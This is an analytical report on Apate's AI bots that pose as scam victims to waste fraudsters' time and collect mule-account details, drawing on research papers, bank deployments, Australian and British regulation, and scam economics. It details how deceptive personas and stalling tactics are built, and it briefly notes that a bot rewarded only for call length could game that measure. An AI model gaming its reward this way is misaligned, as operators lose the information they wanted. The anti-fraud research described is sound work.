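The hard part is finishing all three steps in time. Kaafar told McCarty Carino that the bots have about 300 milliseconds to reply, roughly what people expect from each other in conversation. HKU SPACE's *Build real-time voice applications with Amazon SageMaker AI and vLLM*, a Hong Kong college's copy of an AWS tutorial, explains that traditional speech recognition services are too slow for live conversation because they need the whole recording before they start to transcribe it. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI Inference now supports bidirectional streaming* (2025) announced that SageMaker could return a partial transcript while the caller is still speaking, so a language model can start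 on the reply before the sentence ends. Apate uses this feature, but Kaafar gave his 300-millisecond figure ten months before the announcement. If the figure was right, Apate must have had another way to save time by then.

To reply quickly, the bot also has to know when the scammer has finished speaking. Someone who reads out a web address may pause for half a second between its parts. A bot that replied after 300 milliseconds of silence would talk over the rest of the address, but one that waited 1.5 seconds, as Lenny does, would seem slow. The software therefore has to use the words as well as the silence to judge whether the sentence is complete.

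When the scammer interrupts, the bot has to stop speaking at once, and its record of the conversation has to end at the last word the scammer heard. Otherwise the bot may later refer to something it never got to say.

The bot's character helps cover for errors and delays. If speech recognition garbles a sentence, a bot playing a flustered pensioner can ask the scammer to repeat it. A pause of several seconds seems natural if the pensioner has said she is looking for her glasses, but not when she is saying hello.

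More careful planning would make the bot slower. In *Game of Phones*, Basta, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) estimate that a bot that consults a language model three times per turn, partly to choose its next tactic, would take 1.5 to 6 seconds to reply. They consider this acceptable because human scam-baiters get away with pauses of 3 to 5 seconds. But 6 seconds is longer than that, and converting speech to text and back would add to the delay. Even 1.5 seconds is five times Kaafar's limit. Apate's phone bots probably plan more simply, or say "um, hang on" while the language model finishes.

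Apate doesn't seem to have said which language model writes the bots' lines, how the software picks its next move, or how it handles interruptions. A picture caption in *靠装傻把骗子聊到破防，这家公司的员工把“挨骂”当KPI* (宁, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, mentions an in-house language model for training the bots, so the company may not rely only on other firms' models.

### Characters and training

Kaafar calls each bot's character a "perfect victim". He told CIO&Leader that the team gave each one a name when there were only about a hundred.

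Some of Apate's bots are slow to react, some ask question after question, and some can't work a phone. They have catchphrases, hesitate and use filler words. They also use Australian slang and swear, according to Startup Daily's *A smack in the bots* (2025). The swearing probably helps, because a victim who stayed as polite as an ordinary chatbot under pressure would sound odd.

The bots also adapt their confusion to the scam. If the caller claims to be from technical support, the bot fails to follow the instructions and gets the caller to explain them again. If the caller is in a hurry to get card details, the bot acts anxious and clumsy. The bot has to say hello before it can identify the scam, so it can change its behaviour during the call but not its voice.

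Kaafar's team needed recordings of scams to train bots like these, but real victims rarely make any. *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues, 2023) instead used calls that scam-baiters had published on YouTube. The scammers in those calls believe for most of the conversation that the victim is real, so their scripts and pressure are genuine. Macquarie University's *Tricks used by phone scammers exposed in new study* reported in 2022 that the team had transcribed more than 300 of these calls, about 100 hours in total. Software then searched the transcripts for key phrases and common changes of topic, which reveal the steps of a scam script. Molloy says the first bots were also trained on scam emails and social media chats.

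GetApp's *Apate Reviews, Prices & Ratings* (2026), a software directory listing probably based on Apate's own description, mentions two kinds of training for the current phone bots. In fine-tuning, the company adjusts a language model until its replies resemble those in scam-baiting calls. In reinforcement learning, the software tries different replies and is trained to favor the kinds that keep scammers on the line longer.

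A bot could score very well on this measure by chatting about the weather for an hour without learning where the scammer wanted the money sent. This may be why Apate gives its text bots "missions", such as getting a bank account number or a crypto wallet address.

YouTube calls are also a biased sample. People tend to publish the calls that went well, and the supposed victim is a performer who knows it is a scam. This bias would be a serious problem for a study of real victims, but it matters less to Apate, which wants its bots to behave like good baiters. The bots may also pick up baiters' habits that scammers have learned to recognise.

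### A repair that never gets done

宁 describes a six-minute demonstration in which a bot plays Angelina, a woman in Sydney. The caller claims to be from a network company and wants her to install "repair software", which in a real scam would probably let the scammer control her computer. The last column of the table matches what Angelina does to tactics from the list of ten in *Game of Phones*.

| What the caller does | What Angelina does | Tactic |
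|---|---|---|
| Reports a fault on her home network | Says she is hopeless with technology | Pretended naivety |
| Tries to start the repair | Takes 30 seconds to remember where her router is | Delay |
| Sends her to a website for the software and mentions a possible extra charge | Opens the browser, types the address, then says the window has vanished | Technical difficulty |
| Waits for the download | Complains that it is slow and asks what has gone wrong | Counter-questioning |
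| Keeps waiting | Worries aloud about a car loan payment due next week | Conversational diversion |
| Keeps waiting | Goes to get a glass of water | Delay |

Angelina never refuses anything. A patient caller could help her past each obstacle, and gets a little closer to the goal each time. By the time the download starts, the caller has spent several minutes on her and would have to start again with somebody else if they hung up. The caller also learns from her remark about the car loan that she has a bank account and regular payments, which makes her worth some effort.

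The download can't finish because the bot has no computer to run the software on. A voice-only bot has to keep the caller at this stage or give a reason why the next stage fails too.

This was a demonstration, so it shows how Apate wants a call to go, not how calls usually go. Niesche describes another call, in which a scammer from a fake Amazon fraud department talked to a bot for seven and a half minutes about a $999.98 MacBook Pro and wanted card details to "cancel" the purchase. A bot can put off such a request for a while, but eventually it has to give a false number or an excuse.

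Some calls last much longer, but how often is unclear. Kaafar told McCarty Carino that conversations of 20 to 27 minutes were very common and that some had gone on for hours. Yet he told Australia's Economic Accelerator that the longest in actual use was 54 minutes, and GSMA reports the same maximum for the TPG pilot. TPG's conversations averaged 2.6 minutes in the first four months, so at most 13% of them could have lasted 20 minutes or more, even if all the others had ended immediately.

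### Bots against simulated scammers

The fullest public account of how to build such a bot is *Bot Wars Evolved* (Basta, Atkins and Kaafar, March 2025), in which language models played both scammer and victim in 3,200 written conversations. The paper lists only Macquarie University as the authors' affiliation, but Kaafar was already Apate's chief executive, and Nardine Basta belonged to the university team that developed the first bots. Macquarie University's *Pitting AI Against Phone Scams* also describes a joint project with Apate and CommBank, led by Kaafar, that was under way when *Bot Wars Evolved* came out. But *Bot Wars Evolved* describes a research system, and Apate's product may work differently.

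Each model in Bot Wars gets a prompt, a set of written instructions with two layers. For the victim, the base layer sets broad limits on the character, such as an age range, and leaves the model to invent the rest. The behavioural layer lists ways to prolong the conversation. The victim can feign technical confusion, ask for clarification, partly comply, show interest, make excuses or put off a decision. Before each reply, the victim model reasons through what the scammer is doing and which response fits. The scammer's prompt has the same structure, with tactics for one of four scams: fake technical support, a threat about the victim's social security number, a refund, or a reward.

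The scammer tries to get as much personal information as possible, while the victim tries to prolong the conversation and reveal little. Each reply can have up to 30 words, and each conversation up to 50 turns. The models receive only the last 20 messages, so a date of birth that the victim invents at the start is no longer included by the middle of a long conversation, unless it comes up again.

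OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the French model Mixtral, and the Chinese model DeepSeek each played the victim. Mixtral and DeepSeek also played the scammer, but the researchers kept OpenAI's models out of that role on ethical grounds. Each of the eight pairings had 100 conversations for each of the four scams. All four models are now well out of date.

GPT-4 graded the conversations on a scale from 1 to 3. The victims scored 2.84 to 3 for naturalness, but the scammers scored only 1.23 to 2.29. GPT-4 scored highest as a victim, averaging 2.99. Mixtral did worst, partly because it blanked out personal details and wrote its reasoning into the dialogue.

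The paper's summary says DeepSeek kept scammers talking longest, but its results section says GPT-4 did. The results section is almost certainly right, because *Game of Phones* reads the averages off the earlier paper's chart as about 35 turns for GPT-4, 23 for DeepSeek and 21 for Mixtral.

Basta and colleagues compared the bots' replies with 338 transcripts of YouTube baiting calls, 179 hours in all, and drew the simulated scammers' tactics from the same calls. Human baiters usually spoke 15 to 30 words at a time, and GPT-4 came closest to that. In refund scams, the human baiters gave away 0.8 pieces of personal information per call. GPT-4 gave away 1.2 when DeepSeek played the scammer and 0.7 when Mixtral did. GPT-3.5 revealed almost nothing, which isn't necessarily good, since a real scammer who gets nothing will soon hang up.

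The figures on personal information are less reliable than you would expect from 3,200 conversations. Most of the accompanying percentages are exact multiples of ten, so there were probably about ten conversations for each combination of pairing and scam, not a hundred.

The larger limitation is that the bots were talking to other models, whereas the human baiters were talking to criminals. *Send to which account?* (2025), a paper about a system that emails real scammers, describes Bot Wars as "adversarial self-play". The researchers blame the scammer models' repetitiveness on ethical guidelines in their training, so the victim bots faced weak opponents. The conversations were also in writing, so they didn't test voices, delays or interruptions. GPT-4's high marks came from GPT-4 itself. The experiment shows that a language model can stay in character and produce plausible reasons to stall,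 but not that a real scammer would believe them.

*Game of Phones*, the follow-up by Basta, Kaafar and two other Macquarie researchers, looks at which tactics work best. The scammer wants four details of a payment card: the name, number, expiry date and security code. After each turn it receives a score

U = 1/(1 − F) + 5(1 − e^(−0.15r)) − 5t/50 + W

where F is the share of the card details it has, r is the number of other personal details, and t is the number of turns so far. W is 15 if the scammer hangs up early, 100 if it has all the card details, and otherwise zero. The researchers cap the first term at 100, since it would be infinite at F = 1. The victim's score is −U, so whatever one side gains, the other loses.

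Half the card details are worth only 2 points and three quarters are worth 4, because an incomplete card is of little use. By turn 25, the scammer has lost 2.5 points for the time it has spent, which is more than the card details are worth if it has less than 60% of them.

Basta and colleagues ran 100 games with each of three models, with the same model playing both sides. Between games, the models adjusted their tactics based on the results of the previous 20 games, without any retraining.

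| Model | Average turns | Games the scammer won | Games in which it got all the card details | Victim's most common tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 42 | 41 | 13 | Counter-questioning (70% of turns) |
| GPT-4 | 35 | 49 | 11 | Delay (34%) |
| Mixtral | 29 | 88 | 24 | Delay (27%) |

Under the game's rules, a scammer who doesn't get all the card details can win only by hanging up, so Mixtral's scammer must have hung up in 64 of its 88 wins. The paper's count of tactics shows almost no hang-ups, but that doesn't fit an average of 29 turns, since a game runs to 50 turns unless the scammer gets all the details or hangs up. If the table is right, these bots failed mainly by losing the scammer's interest, and less often by giving too much away.

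The researchers also calculated each model's Nash equilibrium, the mix of tactics for each side at which neither could do better by changing only its own. The victim's mix includes delay for all three models. Counter-questioning makes up 72% of the victim's mix for DeepSeek and 11% for Mixtral. But these mixes are best against a scammer played by the same model, and a human scammer may lose patience with a victim who keeps answering with questions.

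Reassurance doesn't seem to explain the bots' losses. The paper suggests that bots are vulnerable to a scammer who soothes them, because reassurance was the scammer's main tactic in the games they lost, but it was about as common across all games. For DeepSeek, it made up 61% of the scammer's moves in lost games and 64% in all games. For Mixtral, the figures were 58% and 60%.

### What experienced baiters do

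People who bait scammers for years do far more than improvise excuses. In *Beyond the Prank*, Alsyefi, Edwards and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who bait technical support scammers. The researchers, from the University of Bristol and Louisiana State University, hid which kind of scam they were studying so that applicants couldn't invent the right experience to get the $30 fee. To test their screening, they also interviewed two applicants who had failed it, and both turned out to be frauds. The study relies on baiters' own accounts of their work, and many of the baiters came from overlapping communities.

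About half of the baiters prepare a character before they call. One keeps a cheat sheet for each persona, listing a false birthday, address, social security number and card numbers. Another finds it hard to keep track of these details, because a scammer may ask for the same one twice. Keeping track should be easy for a bot if its software stores the details separately from the conversation.

Voices are harder to get right. One baiter said that scammers get suspicious of voice changers that sound full of static, and that too many baiters use the same "old lady voice". Some baiters prefer hardware voice changers because they find them more convincing than software. Scammers could also learn to recognize Apate's bots if thousands of its personas share a few synthetic voices.

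The baiters prepare mostly for what happens after the scammer asks for access to the computer. Almost all of them let scammers into a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and many fill it with browsing history, photos and documents, which for an elderly persona might include recipes and family pictures. One added a fake webcam because scammers grow suspicious of a laptop without a camera. When it is time to pay, baiters may open a fake banking website that shows invented balances and transfers.

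Some baiters continue the act away from the computer. One took scammers on an imaginary trip to buy gift cards, with sound effects for the car and the shop, and also played the shop assistant. Another avoids online banking by claiming to use a small local bank with no website.

Angelina has none of this equipment in the demonstration, and Apate hasn't described giving its phone bots a simulated computer. Alsyefi and colleagues cite earlier research in which technical support scammers took an average of 17 minutes to get to the payment. A bot that can stall only by voice has to keep delaying the download for all that time, while a human baiter can let it finish and move on to the next problem. One baiter said a typical successful call lasts two to three hours.

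Experienced baiters also know how to handle pressure. One, playing an old woman, asks an aggressive scammer whether he would talk to his mother like that. Another laughs at threats. These baiters listen to their recordings to see what they could have done better, and some get advice from other baiters over a voice channel during a call. A language model could easily produce the line about the scammer's mother. But it also has to predict whether the line will shame him into continuing or make him hang up, which depends on his tone, and tone is easy to lose when software turns speech into text.

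Most interviewees were open to using AI, although few had tried a bot that runs the whole conversation. One dismissed Lenny because scammers "catch on very quickly". Another preferred to handle calls personally and keep control of them. The interviewees advised basing bots on real scam scripts, giving them more varied voices, and matching each persona to the scam.

One baiter, who has more than a million followers, wanted 30 bots talking at all times to a call centre with 30 staff. Most interviewees also wanted bots to collect something they could report, such as payment details or phone numbers. One of them considers a call successful only if it produces a bank account number, the bank's name, and the account holder's name and address.

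## What do the bots find out, and why do banks pay for it?

The bots find out where scammers want money sent, and which phone numbers, web addresses, scripts and false identities they use. Apate sells these details as scam intelligence. Banks usually learn them from a customer who has already lost money, as Сизов notes, so getting them from a bot gives a bank a chance to stop the next payment. Banks also have a legal reason to pay, because Britain already makes them refund many scam victims and Australia will impose new duties on them in 2027.

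### What a conversation yields, and when

The National AI Centre's *Apate.ai*, an entry in the Australian government's directory of AI companies, lists mule accounts, phone numbers, web addresses, scripts and impersonated brands among the platform's outputs. Customers can look these up on a web portal or feed them straight into their own software. Scammers give them away at different points in a conversation, roughly in this order:

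| Item | When it appears | What somebody can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number or profile | Before anyone speaks | An operator or app can block it, though a displayed phone number may be false |
| Impersonated brand | In the first few sentences | The real company can warn its customers |
| Script | Bit by bit, as the scammer answers doubts | A bank can teach its staff and customers to recognise it |
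| Web address or app | When the victim agrees to a first step | A hosting company can take it down, and operators can block it |
| Bank account or crypto wallet | When the victim agrees to pay | Banks and crypto exchanges can stop payments to it |

The most useful information the bots can collect is where the scammer wants the money sent. Scammers usually don't reveal this until the victim seems ready to pay, so a bank has a reason to want long conversations even if it doesn't care about wasting scammers' time.

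In some scams, the caller never has to name an account to receive the money. The caller from the fake Amazon fraud department, for example, wanted card details instead. A bot on that call can learn the script, but not where the money would have gone.

Telecom operators want different information from the same calls, to help them decide which calls to stop. According to GSMA's *Apate.ai*, a web version of the case study on TPG, Apate also analysed how the callers behaved and when they were busiest, and TPG used the results to refine the rules for blocking calls.

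Kaafar told McCarty Carino that Apate designs its bots either to waste time or to reach "a particular objective", and that they compete with each other to get information no other bot has. He didn't explain how the competition works, but the aim makes sense because collecting the same account number again adds nothing. Some evidence suggests that steering a bot towards an objective helps. *Send to which account?* cites Puppeteer, an earlier research system that combined a language model with a fixed plan of conversation stages. In controlled tests of an Amazon refund scam, Puppeteer extracted a shipping address 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a language model without the plan.

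Disclosure takes much longer in scams that build trust first. *Victim as a Service*, an October 2025 paper by researchers at the University of California San Diego, describes CHATTERBOX, a system designed for these scams. It does not cover urgent scams such as fake technical support. Its main target is "pig butchering", in which a scammer befriends or romances a victim for weeks before bringing up an investment.

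CHATTERBOX has 37 personas. The researchers gave each one a common name and a home in a large American city, so that none would match a real person. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to invent each persona's job, family, finances and favourite television shows. The personas are lonely and trusting, and reveal more about themselves as the conversation goes on. Software keeps their social media profiles active by liking and reposting things. Scammers often ask for photos, so each persona has a set of computer-generated selfies. Several personas share a gender-neutral first name, such as Alex or Casey, so they can share a WhatsApp account. People monitor the conversations.

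The researchers describe one 28-day conversation from a pilot version as representative. A scammer greeted "Jason", a 53-year-old software engineer, on Truth Social, and after five days asked to move to WhatsApp or Telegram. The conversation over the next five days included photos, chat about meals and exercise, and a link to an article about bitcoin. The scammer then offered investment advice and asked about Jason's account at Coinbase, a crypto exchange. On day 12, the scammer asked him to install a trading app from outside Apple's official store. Jason never installed it, and the researchers eventually ended the conversation.

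It took 12 days to get anything an investigator could trace to the theft itself. The conversation also seems not to have revealed everything, because victims of this kind of scam pay in through the fake app. A bot that can't install the app may never learn where the money goes, just as Apate's Angelina could never finish her download.

### How often scammers reveal an account

The best independent measurement comes from *Send to which account?*, which Siadati and two colleagues published in September 2025. They analysed five months of emails from a working scam-baiting system. Using ten invented identities, the system wrote to 2,638 addresses found in spam traps and on other scam-baiting platforms. ChatGPT drafted the replies, and a person checked each one before sending it. For 120 days the checkers sent the drafts unchanged, and for 34 days they could edit them. The two sides exchanged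 18,797 messages.

Only 48.7% of the scammers answered the first message. About half of the addresses that did not reply had already stopped working. Apate's bots mostly wait for scammers to make contact, so they should avoid many of these failed contacts.

Scammers revealed a mule account in 466 conversations, or 17.7% of the addresses contacted. *Send to which account?* gives a headline figure of about 32%, which excludes scammers who never replied but is inconsistent with the paper's 48.7% reply rate. At that rate, 1,285 scammers replied, and 466 is 36% of them. The 32% figure is correct only if 1,468 replied, the number left after subtracting the 1,170 addresses that the paper elsewhere lists as silent. Other passages give the number of successful conversations as 509 and as 33, but 466 is the most credible count because it matches the separate rates for the two phases.

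The discrepancy affects the paper's conclusion that human editing made disclosure slightly more likely. Among scammers who replied, Siadati and colleagues report disclosure rates of 34% with editing and 31% without. With the lower count of replies, the rate without editing rises to 37%. Among all addresses contacted, the rates are 17.3% with editing and 17.8% without. The data are therefore not good evidence that editing helped, which is encouraging for Apate, because its phone bots can't wait for a person to approve each sentence.

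Editing may have sped up disclosure, which took an average of 3.8 days with editing and 8.9 days without. But the phase with editing lasted only 34 days, which left less room for slow disclosures, and the slowest in either phase took more than 120 days. Across both phases, half of the disclosures came within 3.3 days and about a fifth within 24 hours.

Siadati and colleagues also conclude that persistence helps, because successful conversations averaged 23 messages and unsuccessful ones seven. This reasoning is partly circular, since much of the extra length came after the scammer had given the account number. The median disclosure came after eight messages, but the median successful conversation ran to 18, and a scammer who expects a payment has good reason to keep writing.

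The bots used nearly identical wording in many conversations, such as "could you please provide the bank account details". A scammer who runs several email addresses might notice the repetition, and this weakness could get worse as such systems grow.

These results are independent of Apate, but outsiders can't easily check them. The data came from an unnamed business under a confidentiality agreement, and one of the three authors works for a company called Cybera. The 17.7% figure counts account numbers that scammers supplied, whether or not a bank later closed the accounts.

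Apate reports that its bots have collected more than 250,000 items of scam intelligence, or about one for every ten of its 2.5 million conversations, but it isn't clear what counts as an item. If every phone number and impersonated brand counted, TPG's 590,000 calls alone would probably have produced more than that, so the total may leave out repeats or cover only some kinds of item. The one-in-ten rate can't be compared with the 17.7%, which covers only mule accounts and comes from conversations with known scammers.

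GSMA reports that the TPG pilot identified more than 20,000 impersonated organisations. Mass callers tend to pose as a small number of household names, so 20,000 different organisations is hard to believe. The figure is more likely the number of calls in which the software recognised a false identity, which would be about one in fourteen calls.

Apate also told TechCrunch that an Australian bank had used its data to foil 22 scam operations. 杨 lists this bank separately from CommBank without naming it, so Apate may have a second bank as a customer. The figure is hard to judge because an "operation" could be anything from a call centre with a hundred staff to a single fake website.

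### From the bot to a blocked payment

The scammer who posed as Elon Musk shows how a bot can uncover a mule account. According to Reverseau, the scammer first wanted bitcoin for the Tesla shares. CommBank's bot held out until the scammer supplied an Australian account number and BSB, the six-digit code that identifies a bank and branch. These details were more useful to the bank than a bitcoin address because the institution that holds an Australian bank account can freeze it, while nobody can freeze a private bitcoin wallet.

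The software then raises an alert. CommBank's bots produced 81 alerts in one night for staff to review during business hours. A review is sensible because the scammer may have mistyped the number or given a stranger's account to see what happens. The account holder may also be a victim who thinks they are helping an online partner move money.

CommBank doesn't disclose what it does next. If the account is its own, it could examine recent transactions and freeze the money. If the account is at another bank, CommBank could hold its customers' payments to it, warn those customers, and contact the other bank. CommBank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* (2026) mentions the Fraud Reporting Exchange, a system that helps Australian banks coordinate and recover stolen money.

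If an account number arrives at eleven at night, ten hours could pass before anyone looks at it. CommBank describes the intelligence as "near real-time" and says it helps to generate blocks as well as alerts, so some blocks may be automatic. For the rest, the delay could be expensive, because stolen money moves on quickly. In an Indian case described in Sumsub's *India $2.2M Trading Scam Probe Identifies 20,507 Mule Accounts* (2026), investigators traced the proceeds of an investment scam through more than twenty thousand accounts, about $107 per account, and had frozen only 9% of the money. A bot learns which account the victim is supposed to pay into, and that is where a bank has the best chance of stopping all of the money.

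Mule accounts are easy to replace, however. In July 2026, Apate reported that its bots had found a market in Indian bank accounts. The trade was already well known. *Rent-a-Bank-account scam* (Kochuveedan, 2025) described how fraudsters recruit account holders on social media by offering a commission of 1 to 5% of the money that passes through. *Mule accounts disrupt banks' deposit chase* (Kayastha and Ghosh, 2025) reported around 850,000 mule accounts across some 700 Indian bank branches.

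Blocking a mule account costs a scammer little beyond the money already in it if they can rent another for a few per cent of the takings. The block still protects anyone who is about to pay into that account. But a list of mule accounts goes out of date quickly, so a bank needs a steady supply of new account numbers, which may be why Apate sells a continuing service. Access to a market where people offer accounts for rent could be more valuable than a single account number, because a bank might learn of an account before the first victim pays into it.

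### CommBank's bots, from the pilot to the Pollen Team

CommBank says its pilot with Apate began in late 2024, although Macquarie University had announced it that August. In June 2025 the bank publicly launched the service as "thousands of AI-powered bot profiles" on honeypot numbers. At that stage, Apate ran the bots and CommBank fed the information they collected into its scam controls.

Asian Banking & Finance's *CBA deploys AI bot army to study scam attacks* reports that the bank operates 10,000 voice bots and 2,500 message bots, but those are probably the numbers of calls and texts the bots can handle each day, which is how Startup Daily reported them.

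CommBank's bots began work in August 2025 under a unit called the Pollen Team. The bank estimates that the team's six staff handle 100 times as many conversations as people could without bots (Eyers, 2026, *How CBA is using AI bots to trap and disrupt global scammers*, Australian Financial Review, 23 April).

By then the bots had held 272,000 conversations, an average of 31,000 to 35,000 a month. In an article on 8 September 2026, CommBank put the total at more than 350,000 "message and voice-based interactions". If both counts were current when they appeared, the pace had fallen by about half, to roughly 17,000 a month. The bank may have used an old or heavily rounded figure in September, or scammers may have learned to avoid some of the honeypot numbers or moved to channels where the bots are less active. The bank's James Roberts said in the same article that scammers were shifting from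 SMS to iMessage and RCS, two newer messaging systems.

CommBank's bots almost certainly still use Apate's technology, although the bank's September article describes them as the team's own and doesn't mention Apate. Reverseau reports the Apate connection in its summary of the Financial Review's report. That is second-hand, but it fits the arrangement CommBank announced in June 2025. The most likely change since then is that the bank's own staff now supervise Apate's software. If so, Apate's 2.5 million conversations probably include the Pollen Team's.

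The bank has a separate AI system of its own, which it announced the day after Eyers's article appeared. CommBank (2026) describes an agent that looks for new fraud patterns in payments data and writes rules to catch them. Staff approve the rules before they take effect. The agent doesn't talk to scammers. CommBank's fraud systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day, including card payments and activity in its app.

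Transcripts can help explain odd patterns in payments data by showing what the scammer told the victim to do. If several scammers tell bots to split a transfer into payments of $900, for instance, the bank could write a rule to look for that. CommBank says its teams have used the agent to update most of the bank's roughly 3,000 fraud rules, and that they can now put a change into effect in minutes instead of days. It doesn't say how many of the changes began with something a scammer told a bot.

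### Who pays when a customer is tricked

Banks have traditionally refused to refund customers who sent the money themselves, even if a scammer had tricked them, so they had little financial reason to look for mule accounts. Britain changed that in October 2024, when its payments regulator began requiring refunds for most victims of "authorised push payment" fraud, in which a scammer persuades somebody to make a bank transfer. The limit was initially £85,000 per claim, and the victim's bank and the bank that received the money each paid half of the refund.

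Because the two banks split the cost, a bank that holds a mule account now loses money when a scammer uses it, even if the victim banks elsewhere. Both banks therefore have a reason to pay for the account number. The rule covers transfers between British accounts, so the number of a British mule account is also more useful to them than the address of a crypto wallet. The rule may help explain why Apate wants an office in London.

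Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, requires banks, telecom operators and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams. Most of these duties start on 31 March 2027, according to 张. The framework doesn't make banks refund every victim, but customers will be able to seek compensation from a company that fails in its duties, and regulators will be able to fine it.

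For a bank with these duties, a contract with Apate is evidence that it has taken steps to find scams. The contract also creates a risk, because a bank that has received an alert about a mule account can hardly argue that it had no reason to suspect the account. A customer who pays into that account the next day then has a stronger claim against the bank. A bank that buys scam intelligence therefore needs enough staff or automatic controls to act on it.

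CommBank's pilot began before parliament had passed the framework, so the framework can't be the whole reason for the bank's interest. Australian banks were already under some pressure. *The Rising Toll*, a newsletter from ThreatMark, which sells fraud detection software, reports that the financial regulator ASIC accused HSBC of having inadequate fraud controls and answering customers' complaints too slowly. Banks also want to keep customers who might leave after losing their savings.

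The service is probably cheap by a big bank's standards. Apate hasn't published its prices or revenue, as 张 points out, but CommBank spent more than A$900 million in the 2025 financial year on preventing fraud, scams, cyberattacks and financial crime. Apate's total funding from investors is about 1.5% of that. CommBank could afford to pay for the bots on the chance that they help, so the fact that it pays is only weak evidence that they do. Its customers' scam losses fell by a reported 76%, but the bank also had several other protections in place at the time.

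## Does wasting scammers' time protect anyone?

Wasting scammers' time probably protects some people, but fewer than the published savings figures imply, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. A scammer talking to a bot can't talk to a real victim, so the benefit depends on how many hours the bots take up and how much the scammers would have stolen in those hours.

### How long the conversations last

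TPG and Apate usually publish the number of conversations together with the time they took. Dividing one by the other gives the average length.

| Published figures | Total hours | Average per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 280,000 TPG calls and 100 days (August 2025) | 2,400 | 31 seconds |
| 435,000 TPG calls and seven months (December 2025) | 5,100 | 42 seconds |
| The disputed 600,000 TPG calls and 500 days (2026) | 12,000 | 72 seconds |
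| 2.5 million conversations, including texts, and 17 years (October 2026) | 149,000 | 3.6 minutes |

The longest call in TPG's pilot was far longer than a typical one. GSMA puts it at 54 minutes, about a hundred times the average, while Reverseau puts it at 31 minutes, perhaps from a slightly earlier count.

TPG's calls seem to have grown longer. The 155,000 calls between the August and December reports lasted about 113 days in total, or roughly a minute each. If the 500-day figure is right, later calls averaged two and a half minutes. The bots may have improved, TPG may have sent them fewer silent robocalls, or Apate may have changed how it counts. The seven-month figure also appears in *Targeting scams* (2026), the annual report of the National Anti-Scam Centre, the government body that runs Scamwatch. But the telecom industry's association wrote that passage, so it isn't an independent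 check.

The company-wide average of 3.6 minutes is harder to interpret because it depends on how Apate times text conversations. CommBank's bot spent two days messaging the fake Elon Musk. If Apate counts all of that time, about 3,100 such conversations would add up to the 17 years. If it counts only the minutes the scammer spent reading and typing, the same conversation might add two or three hours.

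According to some accounts, Apate wastes "millions of hours" of scammers' time a month. But Apate reports a total of seventeen years for its whole history, or about 149,000 hours. Even one million hours in a single month would be nearly seven times that total.

The 149,000 hours that Apate's bots have taken up are a very small share of the time scammers work. A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year, so this is about 75 working years. Reverseau cites a United States Institute of Peace estimate that 500,000 people around the world work as scammers, which makes the total 18 minutes for each of them. TPG's pilot took up about 2,600 hours in four months, roughly the working time of four full-time callers.

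### Why a victim who never pays is expensive

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained why scammers care so much about unprofitable targets in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). In his model, a scammer faces a population in which a share d of people are "viable", meaning that they would end up paying. Each failed attempt costs the scammer C, and each successful one brings a net profit of G. Going after everybody is profitable only if

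d > C/(G + C)

If one person in a hundred is viable, for example, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

Most scammers can't afford to pursue everybody, so they have to guess who is worth the effort. If they pursue a share t of the viable people and a share f of the others, their expected profit from N people is

N × (d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C)

Scammers want to pursue people who would pay and avoid those who wouldn't, but they can't reliably tell the two groups apart. If they pursue more doubtful prospects, they find more victims but also waste more time. When potential victims become rarer, scammers do best by being choosier, which also makes them miss some people who would have paid.

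The number of victims therefore falls faster than the share of viable people. In one of Herley's examples, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure. When one person in ten is viable, the most profitable strategy catches 82% of the viable people, or 8.2% of the population. When one in a hundred is viable, it catches only 34% of them, or 0.34% of the population. The tenfold drop in viable people cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24. In examples where victims are already very rare, another tenfold drop in viable people cuts the number of victims by a factor of 1,000 or more.

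In "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?", Cormac Herley argues that an absurd story saves scammers work. Emails cost almost nothing to send, but talking to each person who replies takes effort. The absurd story puts off people who would have seen through the scam later, leaving the scammer with the most gullible. Herley suggests that defenders could exploit scammers' need to avoid wasted effort by adding plausible targets who will never pay. He notes that scam-baiters already do this, but by hand and for fun.

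Apate's bots are well suited to wasting scammers' time because they act like the people scammers are looking for. A bot that seems confused and willing can keep a scammer on the phone for several minutes, while someone who hangs up right away takes only a few seconds. The bots could also make scammers worse at choosing victims. If enough of the confused old men they call turn out to be bots, scammers have a reason to hang up on real ones too. People who escaped a scam this way would never know it, and they would not appear in any statistics.

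Bots would probably hurt small operations first. Herley considers a scammer who succeeds once in every thousand attempts on average and spends $20 on each. The first thousand attempts have a 37% chance of all failing, which would leave the scammer $20,000 in debt. A scammer who starts with $10,000 has a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. Every bot lengthens these runs of failures, but a large operation can keep going until it succeeds.

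Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails actually succeed. New scammers might be copying a cheap format that once worked. This weakens his explanation of the emails more than his arithmetic, since any business loses money on customers who take up its time and never pay. But the size of the loss depends on costs, profits and success rates that outsiders don't know. Herley describes common estimates of attackers' earnings as little better than speculation.

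### Why the bots' effect is probably small

In Herley's model, bots alone would cause a tenfold drop only if scammers reached nine bots for every real person. Apate is far below that ratio. TPG diverted 435,000 calls to the bots, compared with 37 million that it blocked outright in 2025. Australian operators blocked 492.7 million scam calls that year, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre, so TPG's bots received about one call for every thousand blocked.

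A blocked call takes up almost none of a scammer's time, though, so the bots' share of real conversations matters more. Nobody knows that share, but a rough estimate is possible. Kaafar estimates that Australians receive about two billion scam calls a year. If one in a hundred led to a conversation, they would have 20 million conversations with scammers a year, or a little under one each. TPG's pilot produced about 60,000 real conversations in four months, a rate of 180,000 a year, or 0.9% of the total.

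Scammers can also adapt, most easily by hanging up sooner. A caller who recognises a bot after ten seconds loses little time. The short average call lengths in TPG's pilot suggest that many calls already ended that quickly, although some of those callers were machines.

Scammers can also hire more people. Suppose an hour of a caller's time costs A$10, including wages, phones and rent. The 149,000 hours would then have cost scammers about A$1.5 million, while investors have put about A$14 million into Apate. The scammers' loss would be larger if they missed victims they could have robbed in that time, but an operation that can recruit easily will miss few victims.

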